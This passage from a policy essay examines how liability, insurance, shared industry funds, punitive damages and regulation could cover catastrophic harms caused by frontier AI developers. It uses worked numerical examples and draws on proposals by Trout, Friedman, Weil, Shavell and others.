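Frontier developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Experts may disagree about how much testing is reasonable, but a court could more easily decide whether a company ran the tests it had promised in its framework.

Directors could face more serious consequences for ignoring the plan where a statute requires it, as in California and New York. CLS Blue Sky Blog explains that Delaware directors may be liable in a derivative suit if they intentionally make their company break the law. The usual waiver would not protect them. So directors who knew that the company was breaching its statutory plan would be much easier to pursue than directors who merely approved a weak one.

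The Illinois bill, by contrast, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. This would encourage developers to publish reports, but it could also protect a company whose report described inadequate precautions. It would also give developers a reason to make few commitments and word them vaguely.

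Breaking a published commitment should therefore be strong evidence of neglect, but keeping it should not be a complete defence. Armour and Gordon took the same view of compliance with banking rules. Outside evaluators could help show whether the plan was adequate. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it will let evaluators work inside the company, and the board would find it difficult to ignore a written warning from one of them.

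### Insurance for directors in 2026

Directors of AI companies can still buy insurance that covers claims about AI. Lawrence Fine, a specialist in directors' and officers' insurance at the broker WTW, told Davis in *AI oversight creates fresh governance pressure for directors and officers* that broad AI exclusions had not become widespread. He said one insurer had considered an exclusion for private companies but did not go ahead. Insurers of listed companies had shown little interest in exclusions, partly because their customers mainly want cover for shareholder lawsuits over share price falls.

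That may change after the first expensive claims. Fine said most early lawsuits were about companies that had exaggerated their use of AI, and he expected later ones to involve malfunctions that caused dangerous or costly events. For now, insurers would probably pay much of any new liability for ordinary damages, as they did for Boeing's directors.

According to Fine, the main gap in D&O cover is fines and penalties, so lawmakers who wanted directors to pay personally could make the payment a civil penalty. They would also have to bar the company from reimbursing it. In *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, Irvin, Tucker and colleagues suggest wording that would treat directors as having acted in good faith when they relied on AI-produced information. This is sensible for routine business information, but if it applied to safety tests, a board could rely on an AI system's own assessment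 of its safety and have the company pay for the consequences.

### Moving abroad or staying private

A developer could try to escape either regime by moving, which is easy when a rule depends on where a company is incorporated. In *McRitchie*, which concerned Meta, the Delaware judge warned that companies would leave if the state used its company law to make boards reduce harm to outsiders. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas rather than Delaware. Renta (2025) argues in *Who Will Control AI?* that venture capitalists and founders such as Musk and Zuckerberg have already started a race between states to give insiders more power.

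Rules that depend on where the developer does business are harder to avoid. The model bill would apply if the harm affected a state's residents or if people could use the AI model in that state, wherever the company had its headquarters. LoPucki would require the controllers of any business operating in the United States to accept the authority of American courts. Those who didn't pay what they owed would be barred from doing business in the country, and countries that protected them could face diplomatic sanctions. Few large developers would give up the American market to avoid a liability they hoped never to incur, but the threat would have little effect on a foreign developer with no American customers or assets.

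Some developers might stay private rather than list. In *Shareholder Control and the Delaware Dilemma*, de Fontenay argues that plentiful private capital lets founders keep control even after listing, and that stricter company law could drive large firms away from public markets. Owner and director liability should therefore cover private developers too, even though their shares are harder to value.

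### Start-ups and open models

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that innovation in America often depends on limits to liability. It cites Covid-19 vaccines, rocket launches and social media, all of which had some protection from lawsuits. These examples show that lawmakers have often thought protection worthwhile, but not how much innovation would have happened without it. If the recent jury verdict is right, social media is also a poor example of the policy's benefits.

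A threshold for computing power would spare most start-ups, since few can afford the largest training runs. A charge based on share value would also be lower for smaller companies. The drawback of exempting small companies is that one with a dangerous model is more likely than Alphabet to be judgment-proof. If cheaper training methods let such companies build dangerous models below the threshold, legislators would have to lower it or add a test of capability.

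Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so that anyone can download and alter it. The model bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of its model for five years after release. It would generally exempt small companies that modified the model, so the original developer might have to pay for harm caused by changes it could neither see nor prevent.

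Unlimited owner liability would discourage some useful releases, since the developer often earns nothing from the people who benefit. It would also make the developer more careful about publishing a model that it could never withdraw. A fault-based rule for directors seems better suited to the decision to release. A court could ask whether the board had tested how easily users could remove the safeguards, without holding it liable for every later misuse.

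### Founders who have other motives

Financial penalties deter people who care about money and expect to keep it. Some AI founders may care more about building the technology first, or may believe that somebody less careful will build it if they don't. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its AI. Founders who believe this may accept a large personal risk to stay ahead.

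Liability based on earnings is especially weak against such a person. If an executive had no shares and a salary of $100,000, a cap of three years' pay would limit liability to $300,000. The leaked table suggests that Altman owns no part of OpenAI, so taking back share-based pay might not affect him either. A minimum payment unrelated to salary would help, unless the executive would gladly pay it.

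Losing control might matter more to these founders. Courts in some countries, including Britain, can already ban directors from running companies. A statute could let courts ban anyone whose serious neglect had caused a catastrophe from managing a frontier developer. It could also strip a founder's shares of their extra votes. Anthropic's rules show that founder control can end without destroying the company. If the group that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share without payment. A court could order something similar after proven neglect, although by then the harm might be impossible to undo.

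## What else could cover harm that neither owners nor directors can pay for?

In the running example, a firm with $20 billion of assets causes a disaster that costs $100 billion. Even if its shareholders paid another $20 billion, $60 billion of the victims' losses would remain uncompensated, and payments from a few directors would barely reduce that. The rest would have to come from insurers, other AI developers or taxpayers. Some proposals draw on one of these sources, while others add no money but try to make the firm more careful to prevent a disaster.

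### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The law could ban firms from dangerous work unless they had enough assets to pay for at least part of the harm they might cause. Shavell shows that such a rule keeps out the firms with the least to lose, which would take the least care, but also some firms whose work is worth the risk. In his model, the best minimum level of assets is always below the possible harm, because a firm that could pay for almost all of the harm already has almost the right incentives, and banning it would achieve very little.

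Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* reaches a harsher result for precautions that make an accident smaller rather than less likely. For these, it can be best to exclude everyone who could not pay for the harm in full. The ability to shut down a misbehaving model quickly is one such precaution.

Compulsory insurance adds an insurer's money to the firm's own. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. An insurer that can see the customer's precautions will also charge less for a safer operation. Reducing the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9% then saves $500 in premiums, while an uninsured person would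 expect to save only $100.

Insurance makes a firm less careful if the insurer can't see its precautions. A firm with $40 billion would take the precautions in the running example, because they cost $150 million a year and save it $200 million. Suppose the law made it insure against the whole $100 billion, and the insurer charged the same premium however the firm behaved. The precautions would then save the firm nothing, so it would drop them. Victims would receive full compensation, but disasters would be twice as likely. Shavell concludes that a minimum-asset rule may be better than compulsory insurance in this case.

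### A narrow mandate for frontier developers

No insurer would cover the whole $100 billion, since the largest single policies cover only a few billion dollars. Trout proposes a much smaller insurance requirement for AI, intended mainly to change how developers behave.

He warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. If a wide range of businesses that build or use AI had to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents, insurers would compete for the new customers, exclude catastrophes where the law let them, and learn what to charge from claims as they came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurance companies they own), so no outsider would have a reason to examine them.

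Trout would instead apply the mandate only to the few leading developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure, and captives would not count. After talking to insurers, he expects a few to offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the insured sum. He expects the market would probably fail beyond $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, it would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

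At those prices, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about a day. But the cover would pay for only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so the case for the mandate depends on whether the mutual would make developers more careful. Trout thinks it would, because developers that shared each other's losses would have reasons to inspect one another and to fund safety research together. He points out that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. He also cites studies finding that liability insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, although it sometimes increased routine pollution. This evidence is encouraging, but it may not apply as well to AI, because insurers can compare thousands of storage tanks but only a handful of frontier developers.

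Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more pessimistic. (This is Daniel Schwarcz, not the Steven Schwarcz who proposed a public governance duty.) They base their doubts on insurance against cyberattacks. Most victims of these attacks did not have to report them, so insurers had little data. Criminals also kept changing their methods, and after an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers still judge a company's security largely from questionnaires and set most premiums by its revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

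Cyber insurers often don't learn which safeguards failed, even after paying claims. The lawyers they supply to oversee an investigation may not want that information recorded, in case it helps somebody sue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, reducing their customers' legal exposure without making the technology much safer.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. In 2017, despite two very destructive attacks, they paid out only about 32% of what they collected in premiums. This shows that they charged enough in total, but Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint is that they failed to reward careful customers. Trout's better argument is that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack particular safeguards, and that even a crude premium discourages companies from expanding a dangerous business too quickly. He works for a company that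 sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest, but he acknowledges that pricing each developer's risk would be very difficult.

An insurance mandate also does little unless the law makes developers liable for the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, makes this point against relying on insurance alone. But Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers, and that the public pays for both, partly through higher prices. Expanding liability by making it strict could therefore leave people worse off if it prevented few accidents. This objection is more persuasive for common injuries than for catastrophes, because much of the loss from a catastrophe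 may have no other insurance.

### How nuclear operators share a disaster

American nuclear operators have a much larger pool, and they pay for most of it only after an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the system, and Congress has extended it to the end of 2065. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the agency that licenses American reactors, gives the amounts available in 2025:

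| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge if damages may exceed these sums | About $750 million |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

Operators' liability stops at this total (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If the damage were greater, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. TEPCO expects to pay ¥13.8 trillion in compensation for Fukushima, which is several times the American limit at any recent exchange rate.

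The system costs operators little until there is an accident. Private insurance for a one-reactor site costs about $1.1 million a year. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available, so the accident did not test the operators' shared pool.

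The pool does little to reward individual operators for being careful. An operator that causes a meltdown pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator, and its liability is capped. But because operators share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. However, operators founded the institute only after Three Mile Island, more than twenty years after Price-Anderson became law, so fear of losing public trust and of stricter regulation may have mattered more than fear of shared costs.

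A pool like this would raise very little for AI because there are so few developers. Five companies paying $158 million each would raise $790 million. If four companies had to cover the $80 billion that a fifth could not pay, they would owe an average of $20 billion each.

### Making rival developers pay

Friedman proposes a rule that could produce bills of that size. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability, and models it on the funds through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

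A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose four developers have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 when a fifth leaves $80 billion unpaid. They would owe $32 billion, $24 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion. If the riskiest developer had halved its score beforehand, it would have owed $20 billion instead of $32 billion. Like a charge on shareholders based on computing power, this formula would not reward safeguards.

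Friedman prefers an exhaustion threshold as the trigger, so other developers pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up its own ability to pay. This is his main answer to the worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears the loss. The responsible developer would still lose everything it had, and the unpaid loss would otherwise fall on victims, so moving that loss to rivals gives the developer no new reason to be careless.

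This reply is sound, but it also means the rule gives the developer no direct reason to be more careful. In the running example, precautions would still save the firm only $100 million a year and cost it $150 million. But halving a 1% chance of an $80 billion bill would save its rivals $400 million a year in total, so they would gain even if they paid for the precautions themselves. Friedman expects developers to respond with joint safety agreements, shared research and outside audits. He suggests exempting these agreements from competition law if necessary.

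Friedman recognises that bankrupting a developer might be unwise if it was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less careful company would buy its technology. Its rivals could therefore start paying before it went bankrupt, for example once damages passed a fixed sum. Moral hazard would then be a real problem. If the firm in the example had to pay only the first $10 billion, the precautions would save it just $50 million a year. Friedman would limit this by treating the rivals' payments as loans, or by denying government grants to a developer that needed the payments.

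Shared residual liability would make far more money available to victims than insurance could, because the group would include some of the world's richest companies. But rivals might not be able to supervise each other, because developers guard their models and training methods closely. They might also use a safety agreement to hold back a competitor. A small, careful developer could go bankrupt because of another developer's mistake. The money would be least dependable after a large AI disaster, when victims need it most, because the disaster would probably reduce the value of every developer at once.

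### Punitive damages for a near miss

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, would make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. In an essay for Noema, he argues that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether a disaster gets any larger. But the carelessness that could cause a disaster may first cause smaller accidents that the company can pay for, which Weil (2024) calls "near miss" cases in *The limits of liability*. He proposes that courts add punitive damages in these cases to reflect the larger risk that the accident revealed.

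Suppose the careless firm in the running example has a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage, as well as its 1% chance of the $100 billion disaster. Let p be the annual chance of the disaster, q the annual chance of the smaller accident, and U the harm from the disaster that the firm could not pay for. To make the firm bear the unpaid part of the risk, the punitive damages for each smaller accident should be:

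(p / q) × U

This is a tenth of $80 billion, or $8 billion. If the precautions halved the chance of both events, they would save the firm about $405 million a year on smaller accidents and $100 million on the disaster, so the firm would spend $150 million on them.

The result depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put the chance at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would award $800 million. The precautions would then save the firm about $145 million a year in total, so it would skip them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to vary wildly between courts and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

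The size of the awards is another problem. Trout warns that this new use of punitive damages might breach the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy that guarantee, and the award in the example is 80 times the compensation. Two such awards would also leave the firm with less than $4 billion, so it would have even less to lose from the disaster itself.

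Weil's method also requires smaller accidents to be common enough. If they happened no more often than the disaster, the punitive damages would have to be $80 billion, which the firm could not pay. Weil accepts that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. It can also fail when a warning does too little harm to sue over, or when nobody can tell what danger it pointed to. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of some kind, but a jury would have struggled to judge from it how likely a $100 billion disaster was.

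Punitive damages normally go to whoever brought the lawsuit, so the people hurt in the smaller accident would receive a windfall. The victims of a later disaster would get none of that money unless the state saved it for them.

### State cover at a price set by experts

Under Trout's plan, the state would pay for disasters that private insurers could not cover. It would charge every developer training a model above a certain size a fee for each training run, without waiting for an accident. Taxpayers can provide far more than any insurer. The Japanese state, for example, advanced ¥11.5 trillion to TEPCO. Governments also tend to pay after a disaster even if nobody has paid them in advance, so a fee at least makes developers contribute. But no government could compensate anyone for a disaster that destroyed it.

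The fee has to reflect the risk, or the promise of state money could make developers less careful. The United States once charged nuclear operators for similar protection by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout points out that this rewarded operators for building smaller plants but not for running them more safely.

To set the price, officials would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely each one was. Many of the people who know most work for developers, which want low fees, so Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Experts give their own answer and also predict how the others will answer. The method pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts think that the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the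 group predicted on average that only 20% would say so. That answer's score is:

ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41

The opposite answer scores ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the group predicts. They therefore do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest too.

Trout adds several safeguards. Most of the experts would be independent, a developer's own answers might not count towards its fee, and the state would fine anyone who colluded. But the method only encourages honesty, so if all the experts misunderstand a new danger, they can still agree on the wrong price. Trout says the method needs more testing.

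Trout also recommends that the fee depend on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fee based only on that would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees, so the survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards. If it did, and the experts judged the risks in the running example correctly, the firm would pay $800 million a year for $80 billion of cover if it didn't take the precautions and $400 million if it did.

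The fees would help pay for safety research, which developers tend to neglect because their rivals benefit from it too. Trout would use quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many supporters. It adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, it would receive $16 million, of which the state would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the state would add nothing.

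### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes a simpler approach. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and they could not defend themselves by arguing that a model had acted on its own. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injuries. The institute's accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

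The bill would help victims win, but they could collect only what the developer can pay. According to the bill, the harm could be too large for victims or other businesses to absorb or insure against, yet it does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets. It makes more money available only when several frontier developers helped to create the harmful model, because victims could then collect the full amount from any of them. For instance, a developer that adapted a rival's published model might share liability with that rival. Developers that had nothing to do with the model would owe nothing under the bill, whereas Friedman would make them pay.

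One clause might even reduce the money available. It cancels any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The Institute wants to stop developers from passing the cost to small businesses that use their models, but an insurance policy is also such a contract. A court would probably try to avoid reading the clause as cancelling insurance policies, and legislators could remove the doubt by exempting them.

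The Institute also claims that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe, which is true of developers rich enough to pay for most of the harm. But the firm in the running example takes the precautions only under a negligence rule, and only if carelessness is easy enough to prove. So strict liability is better for very rich developers and for dangers that outsiders cannot investigate, while negligence may be better for a poorer developer whose carelessness would be easy to prove.

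### Rules set in advance

Legislators can also require precautions directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared this with making people pay for harm afterwards. He argued that regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or might never be sued, while liability works better when firms know more than the government about their risks. Liability also avoids the cost of supervising firms that never cause harm. He expected many dangerous activities to need both.

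Regulation can influence a firm that could not pay for a disaster, since the penalty for skipping a precaution can be much smaller than the harm. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing that the firm in the example had skipped its precautions, a yearly fine of just over $300 million would make it cheaper to comply, and the firm could easily pay that from its $20 billion. But the penalty must exceed what the firm saves. Schwarcz and Wolff report that California's 2025 law on frontier AI caps penalties at $1 million, even for major incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

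Rules can also address harm for which nobody could win a lawsuit. Weil, who wants liability to be the centre of AI policy, concedes that it would rarely cover election interference or misinformation. He adds that liability would have little influence on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

The usual reply is that regulators know too little to choose the right precautions. If the firm spent the $150 million on a safeguard that did not work, it would comply without making the disaster any less likely. Friedman argues that AI makes this problem worse, because developers have more expertise than officials and the technology changes faster than the rules. For example, a requirement to audit models above a certain size would miss smaller models that had become just as dangerous.

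This is a good reason to be cautious about detailed technical rules, but the alternatives require much of the same knowledge. Insurers need it to set premiums, juries to set punitive damages, and rival developers to know when to object. Trout accepts that both a government agency and an insurer would find AI risks hard to price. He suggests that private insurers could try out safety standards that governments later make compulsory, as happened with airbags in cars.

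Regulators also need less expertise to collect information than to prescribe safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore support California's focus on making developers report risks and incidents. They think if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier, insurers and regulators would now know much more about which defences work.
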